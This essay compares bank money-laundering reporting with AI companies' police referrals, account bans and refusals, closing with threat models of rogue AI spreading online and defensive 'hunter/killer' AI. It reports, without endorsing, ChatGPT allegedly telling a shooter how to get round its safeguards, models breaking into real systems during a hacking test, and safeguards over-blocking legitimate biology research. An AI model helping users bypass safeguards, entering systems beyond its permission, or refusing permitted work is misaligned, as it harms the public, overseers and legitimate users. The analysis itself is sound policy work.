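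The guidance also says that banks don't have to document a decision not to file. This could reduce reporting, because a bank that has to write up every dismissal saves work by reporting instead. Suppose a report costs $1,000, a written dismissal costs $300 and the fine for a missed case is $100,000. Reporting then costs only $700 more than dismissing, so the bank reports anyone with more than a 0.7 per cent chance of being criminal. Without the written dismissal, the threshold rises to 1 per cent. A $300 reporting fee would have the same effect on the decision, but removing the write-up saves banks money. The change will achieve little, though, if banks keep writing the notes in case an inspector asks for them.

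In April 2026 the agency went further, proposing a rule to "fundamentally reform" banks' anti-money-laundering programmes and improve outcomes for both law enforcement and banks (FinCEN, 2026). The rule would also give FinCEN a larger part in supervision, which it shares with the bank regulators. The agency accepted comments until 9 June 2026.

The idea of judging programmes by their results had been around for years. In 2020 FinCEN asked whether it should define an effective programme partly as one that gives the authorities highly useful information. Many respondents supported the general idea, but some warned that banks would struggle to decide where to spend money if examiners' expectations were unclear or inconsistent. A 2024 proposal would have required every institution to assess its own risks and base its programme on them.

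The obvious ways to judge banks by results can make reporting worse. Counting reports encourages defensive reporting, while measuring the share of reports that investigators use encourages banks to report too few customers. The bank in the earlier example would score best on the second measure by reporting only its 100 most suspicious customers, leaving 40 launderers unreported. Examiners could discover this only by investigating some of the customers the bank had decided not to report.

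## What happens when AI companies must decide whom to report?

OpenAI now refers many more users to the police than it used to, much as a bank might file more reports after a heavy fine. The pressure to refer more users comes largely from a mass shooting by someone whose account OpenAI had banned without telling the police. OpenAI hasn't published whether the police found its referrals useful, so the increase could reflect better judgement, fear of missing another attacker, or both.

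### The account OpenAI banned but didn't report

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had discussed scenarios involving gun violence. Employees then reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen took part, according to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. OpenAI banned the account but chose not to alert the authorities, though some members of its safety team had urged it to, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026).

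O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company did not make a referral because it had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for one.

The user also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users had missed. On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the user's name became public, and then told the police about it.

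The decision not to report is hard to judge fairly in hindsight. The reviewers knew only what the account contained, and O'Leary doesn't say how many other users OpenAI banned for similar conversations. If it banned 1,000 and one became an attacker, a ban was very weak evidence of a coming attack, but if it banned only five, the decision looks much worse. A referral would have given the police eight months to act, though it isn't clear what they could have done if, as OpenAI maintains, the conversations contained no imminent plan.

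Banning the user without a referral also meant that nobody was monitoring them. A bank can report someone like Dennis Pruitt and still keep his account open for the police to watch. OpenAI closed the account it knew about and didn't notice the user's other account.

### A looser test for telling the police

OpenAI has since made its test more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a case without knowing the target, means and timing of the planned violence, because a user may never tell ChatGPT those details. O'Leary dates this work to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI had started to loosen its criteria before the shooting.

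The wording of OpenAI's test for reporting users to the police has hardly changed. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still promises to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The change is in how much a user has to reveal before reviewers conclude that the risk is imminent and credible. The test covers only harm to other people. According to Huxiu, OpenAI directs users who talk about harming themselves to crisis helplines and doesn't report them to the police.

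O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. This is weak evidence that the new criteria work, because OpenAI already knew which account the criteria had to catch. OpenAI could instead test the criteria on every account it reviewed that month and count how many other people it would have reported.

The letter also promises a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. It sets no deadlines or targets for any of these.

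Even the looser test is much stricter than a bank's, since a bank must report any customer it has reason to suspect of laundering. The difference makes sense because a suspicious activity report usually goes into a database that investigators may never search for that customer, while a referral about a threatened shooting may send officers to someone's home the same day.

### From about 30 referrals a year to 200 in a quarter

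The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that OpenAI used to refer 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. At an internal meeting, some employees pushed for more referrals while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports. At that pace, it would make more than 800 a year, 27 to 53 times the earlier rate. The two figures come from different sources and may not count exactly the same thing. ChatGPT's growth could explain part of the increase, but it can't plausibly explain most of it. The looser criteria and a greater willingness to apply them probably matter more.

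The new rate is still low for a service with hundreds of millions of users. If it had 500 million, 800 referrals a year would be one for every 625,000 users. By comparison, American financial institutions file about 4.8 million suspicious activity reports a year.

OpenAI did not break down the referrals by country or outcome. It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with "relevant data" and anonymised examples. The examples would help readers understand how reviewers decide, but because OpenAI will choose them, they can't show what share of referrals were well founded.

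### Two arrests in Florida

Two arrests in Florida give some idea of what a referral can lead to. The better documented one concerns a 25-year-old financial analyst in West Palm Beach whose girlfriend left him in March 2026. Huxiu reports that he kept contacting her from temporary phone numbers after she tried to block him, while telling ChatGPT about his plans. He wrote that he would kill her before the end of the month, and that he would wait outside her gym with flowers and shoot her if she refused to take him back.

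OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, employees reviewed them, and the company told the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the county sheriff's office about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared them with the messages he had sent his former girlfriend, decided that the threat was credible, and arrested him on 29 May. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking, and received eight years' probation.

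This referral was well founded, and the detectives had evidence from outside ChatGPT to support it. But the man had given a target, a method and a date, so he would probably have met OpenAI's old test too. The case is a good argument for reporting explicit threats, but it isn't evidence of whether the vaguer cases OpenAI now refers are worth reporting.

The other arrest followed a report by Anthropic. A woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Wilkins describes the same sequence of an automated flag, a human review and a call to the police. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

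She is charged with making a written threat, so a conviction would establish what she wrote but not that she would have attacked anyone. The Palm Beach case leaves similar doubt, since the man's lawyer said he had no criminal record and no gun. If the police step in early and nothing happens, nobody can be sure whether they prevented a murder or frightened someone who was venting. The number of arrests would therefore be a poor measure of how much violence the referrals prevent.

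### A small team with a growing queue

Human reviewers have to read flagged conversations before OpenAI can refer anyone to law enforcement. In 2025 the company described these reviewers as "a small team" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of messages and "cannot keep up".

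Delays in reporting matter more for AI companies than for banks. A bank has 30 days to report Pruitt after deciding that his deposits are suspicious, and the money trail will still be there. If an AI company took that long to report a user's threat to kill someone before the end of the month, the report might reach the police too late to help.

Suppose software flags 3,000 conversations a day, and each takes 20 minutes to review. The company needs 125 reviewers working eight-hour days. If it has only 100, they can review 2,400 a day, and the backlog grows by 600 a day. After a month, 18,000 conversations are waiting, and a new one waits more than a week if reviewers take them in order. Reviewers can start with the most alarming conversations, but only if the software can identify them.

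Lowering the threshold for automated flags adds far more conversations to the reviewers' queue than loosening the test for a referral, which changes what reviewers do with conversations they have already read. If OpenAI's periodic checks lead it to flag more conversations without hiring more reviewers, it could respond more slowly to the most dangerous users.

Some of OpenAI's newer measures need no reviewer. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI also notifies parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. A mistake here does much less harm than a needless visit from the police, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence. But ending a conversation doesn't warn anyone who might be in danger.

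### What the law requires

US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. For this one kind of crime, the center does for AI companies roughly what a financial intelligence unit does for banks. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026.

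| OpenAI's reports | Period | Number | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police referrals, according to the Wall Street Journal | A typical year | 15 to 30 | One every 12 to 24 days |
| Police referrals, according to OpenAI | July to September 2026 | More than 200 | About two a day |
| CyberTipline reports | January to June 2026 | 126,597 | About 700 a day |

The legal duty only partly explains the gap. An image of abuse is illegal in itself, and software can often recognise a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a list. A sentence about shooting someone may come from a novelist or an angry teenager, so a legal duty to report threats would probably produce weaker reports than the duty to report images does.

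The CyberTipline total doesn't show how many reports led to an investigation or a rescued child. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes changes to help investigators act on reports more quickly, which suggests that reports can still be slow to use even when companies have a legal duty to report and an established recipient.

The federal Stored Communications Act lets a company disclose a user's data in an emergency to prevent death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to, according to a legal analysis that Huxiu cites. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) also finds no clear legal obligation for chatbot companies to report threats of violence, and suggests that the dispute inside OpenAI could make Congress more interested in creating one.

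The law on therapists is a possible model for such a duty. In 1969 a patient told a therapist at the University of California that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the police but not Tarasoff, and the patient later murdered her. California's supreme court ruled in 1976 that a therapist with good reason to think a patient will seriously harm an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if this means breaking confidentiality.

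That rule would fit some AI cases better than others. A lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* alleges that OpenAI flagged a man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that staff reviewed conversations naming people he was targeting. The company allegedly warned none of them. If the allegations are true, OpenAI knew whom to warn. When a user talks about shootings in general, the company has no particular person to warn. A therapist has usually met the patient and can ask more questions, while an OpenAI reviewer has only the conversations and the account's history.

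### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

Courts may create a duty to report before any legislature does. In April 2026, families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a dangerously defective chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly apologised the week before, according to the plaintiffs' law firm (Edelson, 2026).

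Michigan Public (2026) reports the claim that OpenAI's system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". That phrase may be only the name of a category in the software, so it doesn't prove that the conversations contained a plan. According to CBS News, the plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI, to protect its reputation, rejected its employees' advice to call the Canadian police. O'Leary's letter mentions only the threshold.

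Witnesses to the shooting announced another 30 lawsuits in early September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). In November, it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

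OpenAI also wanted to keep the attacker's conversations secret. A California judge ordered their release, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The order should let outsiders judge whether the planning was credible and imminent, though it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was at fault.

Other lawsuits add to the pressure on AI companies. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported more than 30 earlier ones over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. In June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of failing to warn users about ChatGPT's dangers.

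The effect on reporting depends on what the courts decide OpenAI did wrong. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* mentions an earlier report that ChatGPT had told the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. If OpenAI has to pay because its product gave dangerous help, it has a reason to improve the product. If it has to pay whenever it fails to report a future attacker, the cheapest way to protect itself is to report more people, as banks do in the "crying wolf" model. A court could reduce that incentive by asking whether the reviewers decided reasonably given what they knew.

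### Is OpenAI reporting defensively?

OpenAI probably isn't yet reporting defensively on the scale that American banks do. People review each case, the number of referrals is small, and the company had begun to change its criteria before the shooting. But it has the same incentive as a bank to report too much. If it fails to report an attacker, it can face dozens of lawsuits, while someone it reports needlessly may never find out who called the police.

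Readers cannot judge the quality of the referrals from the published total alone. Suppose OpenAI used to refer 20 people a year, and police considered 12 of them dangerous. It now refers 800. If police consider 480 of those dangerous, the share is still 60 per cent, and OpenAI was failing to report hundreds of dangerous people under the old threshold. If police consider only 40 dangerous, OpenAI now reports 28 more dangerous people a year, but needless referrals have risen from eight to 760.

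To tell these apart, OpenAI would have to ask the police what they found and publish the answers. It would also help to know how many people the police were already investigating. OpenAI could look for missed cases by taking a sample of users it banned but did not refer to the police and checking whether any later faced charges for violence. That would require sharing more names with the police or searching public court records, and it would still leave out attackers the software never flagged.

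### How low should the threshold be?

The threshold rule for alerts partly supports the employees who wanted more referrals. Suppose a needless referral does $20,000 of harm and a mass shooting does $80 million, or $10 million for each of eight deaths. If the police can prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about, failing to report a future attacker costs $16 million on average. A referral is then worthwhile if the user has more than about a 1 in 800 chance of carrying out an attack, and few people would call a risk that small "credible and imminent".

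Even this low threshold wouldn't justify reporting everyone who writes about shooting people. Suppose software flags 200,000 such users a year, and 20 of them will attack. Each user then has a one in 10,000 chance of being an attacker. If reviewers can narrow the group to 2,000 people who include 10 of the attackers, the chance rises to one in 200, and reporting all of them to the police is worthwhile. The police would prevent two attacks, but they would also receive reports on 1,990 people who were never going to attack anyone.

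If the group of 2,000 contains only one attacker, the chance is one in 2,000 and the referrals do more harm than good. The right threshold therefore depends on how well reviewers can identify dangerous people, which the number of referrals doesn't measure.

The calculation also leaves out how other users react. Techdirt argues that demands to hold AI companies liable push them to spy on users and report them to the police. Al-Sibai describes public anger when OpenAI disclosed that it might do this. Huxiu compares the problem with therapy, which works partly because patients believe nobody else will hear what they say. Users who fear a police visit may hide the thoughts they most need help with.

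Future attackers can hide their thoughts too, or switch to an open-weight model. If half of the 10 attackers in the example stopped confiding in ChatGPT and everyone else in the group carried on as before, the police would visit almost as many people but prevent half as many attacks. The chance that a referral concerned a real attacker would fall from one in 200 to about one in 400.

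## Who bears the cost of false alarms?

Banks pay for the staff and software, but false alarms also harm honest customers who lose their accounts and seldom learn why. False alarms at AI companies mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as biologists and security researchers. Nobody has measured the harm to either group well.

### How much work goes into one report?

American banks' estimate of how long a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes is more than ten times the government's. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024) estimates 1.98 hours, while the Bank Policy Institute (2024) estimates 21.41 hours.

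| | FinCEN | Bank Policy Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per SAR | 1.98 | 21.41 |
| Reviewing alerts | Left out | Included, even if no SAR follows |
| Investigating and writing up cases | Included | Included |
| Running the monitoring software | Left out | Design teams left out |
| Hours for the 4.37 million SARs of 2022 | 8.6 million | 93.5 million |
| Cost at FinCEN's $37.79 an hour | $327 million | $3.5 billion |

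The Bank Policy Institute asked 15 banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets, to divide the hours their staff spent on alerts, investigations, drafting and quality checks by the number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) they filed. False alarms therefore raise the resulting figure of 21 hours per SAR. In the institute's earlier survey, banks reviewed about 25 alerts for each SAR. If reviewing an alert takes 20 minutes, staff spend about eight of the 21 hours on alerts they dismiss.

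SIFMA's *Reports by Financial Institutions of Suspicious Transactions and FinCEN Form 111* (2024), a joint letter from five trade associations, says FinCEN left out the alerts because it lacked the information to include them. FinCEN also declined to use the banks' figure, saying that 15 large banks were unlikely to represent the rest. That is a fair objection to the $3.5 billion total, which was calculated as if casinos and small local banks worked the way giant banks do. But 1.98 hours understates the time monitoring takes, because no bank can find its suspicious customers without reading alerts.

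People often cite a much larger figure, $59 billion a year, as the whole cost of compliance in the United States. It comes from Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023), which LexisNexis Risk Solutions commissioned. LexisNexis sells compliance technology, so it benefits if banks think their present methods are expensive. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites the study's $61 billion total for the United States and Canada in a note on the government's plans to measure costs.

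Forrester surveyed 160 managers in the two countries, about 128 of them American, and multiplied the average spending they reported by the number of financial institutions in each country. This method works only if the sample resembles the industry, but 62 per cent of the respondents worked at institutions with at least $10 billion in assets, and none worked at one with less than $100 million. Unless Forrester corrected for size, it treated thousands of small institutions as if they spent like large ones. The $59 billion also covers identity checks and sanctions screening, so it doesn't measure the cost of false alarms.

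Better figures may come from the government. The bank regulators planned a survey of banks in 2025, and FinCEN planned one of other financial firms. Orrick (2026), another law firm, reported in May that FinCEN would first try its survey only on money services businesses, which include the firms migrants use to send money home.

### When closing an account is cheaper than checking it

A bank can lose money on a customer it believes to be honest. It gains from keeping an account only if:

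yearly profit > cost of checks + chance of a fine × size of the fine

A suspicious activity report (SAR) takes a large bank 21.41 hours at $37.79 an hour, so each one costs about $809. If a small shop's account earns the bank $500 a year, a single report makes the account unprofitable, even if no investigator ever reads it.

Remittance firms are harder to check than shops because the bank sees the firm's combined transfers, not the people behind them. Suppose a remittance firm's account earns the bank $5,000 a year. Extra checks take 100 hours a year and cost about $3,800, and the bank estimates a one in 1,000 chance of a $2 million fine, which adds an expected cost of $2,000. The bank would therefore expect to lose about $800 a year, so it closes the account. If the firm's 2,000 customers then pay $2 more for each monthly transfer, together they lose $48,000 a year, which the bank has no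 reason to count. A charity that sends money to a war zone has a similar problem because its bank must check the recipients abroad and earns little from the account.

Better software could help these customers. If it halved the checking time, the bank would make about $1,100 a year from the remittance firm and keep it as a customer. More alerts would add checking time and make the bank more likely to drop such customers.

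Some customers are expensive for banks because official guidance calls for extra scrutiny of them. GAO's *Cannabis Businesses Face Access Challenges* (2026) describes 2014 guidance under which banks should gather thorough information on cannabis businesses and file SARs for certain transactions. At the average cost per report, four SARs a year would cost a bank more than $3,200, though repeat reports probably take less time than first ones.

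The best figure on how common de-risking is comes from the US border with Mexico. GAO estimated from a survey that 80 per cent of banks there (margin of error 11 percentage points) limited or didn't offer accounts for customers at high risk of money laundering because those customers drew closer regulatory oversight (regreport.info, 2018). GAO also concluded that laundering risks probably played a larger part in branch closures there than elsewhere. But banks that limit risky accounts may be refusing some launderers too, and the survey doesn't show how many honest people they turned away.

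According to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026), the US Treasury concluded in 2023 that many such decisions were "indiscriminate" and "overly broad". The federal consumer bureau received 8,056 complaints over three years about closed deposit accounts, and another 3,899 from people who couldn't open one, according to a memo published by the Senate Banking Committee. Most people never complain to a regulator, so the number of people affected is probably much higher, but some of the closures must have been justified.

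### The American dispute over debanking

"Debanking" usually means refusing or closing accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful but unpopular business. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to investigate it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported in October 2026 that the nine largest all had policies that may have led to debanking, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The policies restricted customers in industries such as coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets.

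The cases involve customers on both sides of American politics. Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, reports that PNC refused credit to a media company after employees objected to its owners' conservative views. Capital One turned away a gun rights group and organisations that supported abortion rights. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from internal records.

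The head of the OCC called this "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. It is good evidence that discrimination happened, but after reading about 420,000 pages the OCC could not say how widespread it was. The agency was also acting on an order from a president who is suing JPMorgan for closing his accounts. In one of the OCC's cases, a bank had raised concerns about an anti-immigration charity's views, but the charity withdrew its loan application because it didn't qualify.

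A Reuters count, however, suggests that politics is a rare reason for a closure. Of 8,361 detailed complaints about closed accounts since 2012, only 35 contained the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian", according to Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025). But customers can complain about political bias only if they suspect it, and the OCC found its examples in banks' internal documents.

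Anti-money-laundering rules make these cases harder to judge. The OCC accepts that the rules can justify refusing a customer, but warns that a bank can also use them as a "pretext". Since June 2026, the OCC and the regulator that insures deposits have been barred from criticising banks over reputation risk, the danger that a customer will make the bank look bad. That removes one reason to drop unpopular customers, but it doesn't reduce the cost of checking a remittance firm.

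### Appealing against a secret report

Suppose Ruth Keane, an honest café owner, sells her late father's boat to a buyer who pays cash in three instalments. She deposits each one as it arrives. Her deposits follow the same pattern as those of Dennis Pruitt, the invented tile-shop owner, so her bank files a SAR and closes her account. She has a sale contract that would explain the deposits, but she doesn't know she needs to show it to anyone.

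As the Cato Institute (2026) explains, the law forbids her bank to reveal even that a SAR exists. The rule has a good purpose, because Pruitt would move his money and warn the drug dealer if he knew about a report on him. But if the bank explained every account closure except those of reported customers, Pruitt could infer from its silence that it had reported him. The bank's safest policy is therefore to explain no closures, even those that had nothing to do with crime.

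American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* describes complaints from customers who said they had no warning that their accounts would be closed and then waited 30 to 60 days for their money. The Cato Institute's *Understanding Debanking* argues that a report can count against a customer even if no investigator uses it, because the bank risks a large fine if it keeps an account that later proves criminal.

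Tennessee and Idaho now let customers of the largest banks ask for written reasons, which the bank must give within 30 days in Tennessee and 14 in Idaho. A bank could tell Keane that her cash deposits were far above her usual takings without mentioning a report. That would help her, but it would also teach Pruitt what to avoid. An independent reviewer who could read the SAR and ask Keane for documents, without telling her what the SAR contained, would protect both her and the investigation.

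### Who can read the reports?

Once a bank has filed a report, tens of thousands of officials may be able to search for it. The Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that, as of 2019, about 14,000 people outside FinCEN could search its database directly. By then FinCEN had also given complete copies of the data to 11 agencies, which opened them to about 35,000 more users.

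The audit found little record of why the agencies needed copies. FinCEN had not documented its original decision to offer them or its review of each agency's request. Its policy required it to reconsider each agency's need at least every five years, and the auditors found no evidence that it had done so. One internal list of agencies with copies included 13 agencies, and another included 14. The OCC, which later investigated the banks over debanking, had a copy for more than ten years without a written agreement.

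FinCEN must also publish a notice explaining how it uses people's records. The latest notice, from 2014, doesn't clearly mention the copies. Keane therefore can't learn from it that 11 agencies may hold her report, and she can't ask anyone to correct a report she doesn't know about.

These copies matter more than the direct searches, because about 96 per cent of all searches of the data in fiscal 2025 went through agencies' own systems. The audit doesn't establish that anyone misused the data, and a later report in the series is meant to cover that subject. FinCEN accepted all 14 recommendations and has updated more than 70 per cent of its agreements with agencies. It planned to publish a new notice in 2026.

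### Biologists and security researchers

Anthropic's screen for weapons requests stops about one exchange in 2,000, averaged over all users. If all the refusals fell on the 1 per cent of traffic that came from people working in biology and chemistry, the screen would stop one in 20 of their exchanges. Someone in that group who sent 40 requests a day would get two refusals, while a novelist or an accountant might never see one. A refusal rate for biologists alone would measure the burden on research much better than the average does.

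Anthropic has since sharply cut its Fable model's biology blocks. If the safeguards are still as strong, as the company says, the blocks it removed had been hindering researchers without adding any protection. Anthropic published the size of each cut but not how many legitimate researchers it still blocks.

Developers can fairly reply that a block does less harm than it seems to. Most blocked requests to Fable go to an older model, so the biologist still gets an answer, though a weaker one. She can also rephrase the question, an option Keane doesn't have with her deposits. A block does more harm to a security researcher who needs the strongest model to find a flaw before an attacker does.

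Developers can also restore access by checking who the user is, as Anthropic does with the organisations that use Mythos. This should work well for a large hospital or a security company, but it works less well for a student, a researcher in a country whose institutions the vetting staff don't know, or someone who looks for software flaws alone at home.

Vetting can exclude people for the same reason that banks drop remittance firms. If a subscriber brings in $60 of profit a year and a proper check takes three hours at $50 an hour, the company loses $90 that year by vetting her. If a university spends $600 to get 100 researchers approved, the cost is $6 each. Organisations therefore get access first, and people who don't belong to one may never get it, however harmless their work is. A university or professional body could vouch for outsiders, but criminals would then have a reason to steal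 or borrow approved accounts.

To find out how much access these schemes restore, outsiders would need to know how many people gave up before applying, how many applied, how many the company accepted and how long applicants waited.

### Banned users

No law like the one on SARs stops an AI company from telling a user why it banned her. It may still prefer to say little, because a precise explanation would help an attacker avoid the next ban. But it could at least name the rule it believes she broke and the date of the conversation. An honest user could then explain, for example, that she teaches toxicology, and a person could check whether that is true.

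Losing access to a chatbot is usually less serious than losing a bank account, because the user can sign up with a competitor the same day. It matters more to a small company that has built its product on one model, or to someone with years of notes in the account.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many banned users were innocent, and appeals don't reveal the number. Suppose a company bans 10,000 people, 1,000 appeal and it restores 100 accounts. If those reversals were correct, at least 1 per cent of the bans were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because some innocent people don't appeal, and a reviewer who reads the same conversation without the user's explanation may repeat the first mistake. The company could get a better estimate by giving new reviewers a random sample of banned accounts, mixed with accounts it didn't ban, and not telling them which were which.

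Short storage periods help privacy but can make appeals harder. US rules require banks to keep their records for five years, while Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days. If a company deletes a conversation after a month, nobody can leak it or search it later, but a user who appeals in the sixth week may have no evidence left.

### People who stop confiding

Police referrals can affect many more people than the users who are reported, because others may stop confiding in chatbots once they hear of an arrest. Even users who think of harming only themselves may stop, because they don't know that OpenAI doesn't report them to the police.

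No one has a reliable count of these people, and a company can't count conversations that never happened. It could compare how often users raised sensitive subjects before and after a widely reported arrest, though other news might also have changed their behaviour. It could also ask people directly in a survey.

The number could decide whether referrals do more good than harm. Suppose a policy prevents two attacks a year but leads 10,000 troubled people to keep quiet. It is plausible that a chatbot would have steered one in 1,000 of them away from suicide, in which case the policy leads to ten deaths, perhaps as many as it prevents. It is also plausible that most of them would talk to a friend or a doctor instead. The policy would then lead to far fewer deaths, and might even prevent some, given the lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides.

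### What a few companies could do with most conversations

More than 11,000 American institutions filed at least one suspicious activity report in 2022, so a customer whom one bank rejects can usually try another. Far fewer companies run the leading AI models. If one of them changes its threshold for banning users or referring them to the police, the change affects hundreds of millions of people at once. Those people also reveal more to a chatbot than to a bank. Keane, for example, may have told a chatbot why she went to a clinic, while her bank may have only a record of the payment.

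AI companies gain the power to decide what counts as suspicious, and governments gain a possible source of information that needs no warrant. Banks already pose this problem, because they may file suspicious activity reports that the law doesn't require. The OCC (2025) warned banks not to use these voluntary reports as a pretext for disclosing customers' financial information, and to file them only after identifying concrete suspicious activity. AI companies also report threats to the police voluntarily, so a similar rule would suit these companies.

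A government could also press companies to act against its critics. In a 2024 case about the National Rifle Association, the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that officials may violate the Constitution if they threaten a third party, such as a financial institution, to suppress speech they dislike. The ruling gives AI companies some protection against open threats, but it helps less when a company guesses what the government wants. According to the OCC, Bank of America tried to win back a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although the reputational risk had hardly changed. An AI company could likewise relax its rules for one political group and tighten them for another without receiving an order.

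Outside audits would limit this power if auditors could see who had read which conversations and why. The Treasury's inspector general could discover FinCEN's missing records because it had access to the agency's documents and staff. But its fieldwork took almost five years, and it published this part of its findings nearly two years later. An auditor of AI companies would have to work much faster, since a company can change its monitoring in an afternoon.

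## Could a defensive AI pursue a rogue system across the internet?

A defensive AI might one day pursue a rogue system across the internet, but the idea is still speculative, and the pursuer could do serious damage itself. Current AI monitors work on computers whose owners have agreed to the monitoring. An AI that pursued a rogue system would have to break into other people's computers, often in other countries. Banks control services that launderers need and wait for the money to arrive, rather than pursuing launderers in this way.

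### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's November 2025 RAND paper assumes an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens both the US government's survival and people's wellbeing everywhere. Vermeer asks what the United States could do quickly and on its own, so he leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

He considers two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to be good at hacking and able to modify themselves as the rogue AI learned to remove them. Ideally, people could switch them off after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

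A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It would need to defeat an opponent that adapts while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that no system could do both. An AI that has to ask permission before each move may lose to one that doesn't, but an AI with enough freedom to win could become a second rogue AI. The hunter's one important advantage would be computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal capacity from one machine after another.

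Vermeer compares these tools with shutting down the global internet and with exploding nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. A shutdown would slow the rogue AI's spread without removing it, and would cut off the people trying to fight it. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses might take about 150 explosions, which other nuclear powers could mistake for an attack.

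He concludes that the AI tools, though "highly speculative", are more likely to work than either alternative. He bases that ranking on reasoning about what each option would need, not on tests, and it partly reflects how bad the alternatives are.

### A worm that removed another worm

Something like a hunter/killer program has already spread across the internet. In August 2003 Blaster, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), infected large numbers of Windows machines through a flaw that many owners hadn't patched. A week later an unknown programmer released another worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer.

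Welchia scanned for new machines so aggressively that its traffic clogged networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada, shut down the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants for several hours, and infected cash machines at two banks. None of these organisations had agreed to let it in. Its author had at least programmed it to delete itself starting in January 2004, a simple version of the off switch that Vermeer wants.

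A defensive AI with access to a data centre could search more carefully than Welchia did, but Welchia was hunting a program that didn't fight back. Welchia also patched the flaw it had used to get in, which kept Blaster from returning. A rogue AI could patch its own computers to keep a defensive AI out. Vermeer's digital vermin would have this problem too, since they could enter the rogue AI's computers only if it had left some way in.

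A modern hunter would also have to decide which computers it was allowed to enter, and current models can get that wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a hacking test in which models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner, the test was connected to the internet, and the models broke into real systems, treating them as part of the exercise. A hunter with the wrong list of targets could make the same mistake on thousands of networks at once.

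Microsoft later offered its own Blaster removal tool through its update service. This was slower than releasing a worm, but computer owners had already accepted the update service, and engineers could test the tool first.

### Can AI agents copy themselves?

Some AI agents can copy themselves onto poorly protected computers when someone tells them to. Nobody has shown that they can survive for long once people start removing them.

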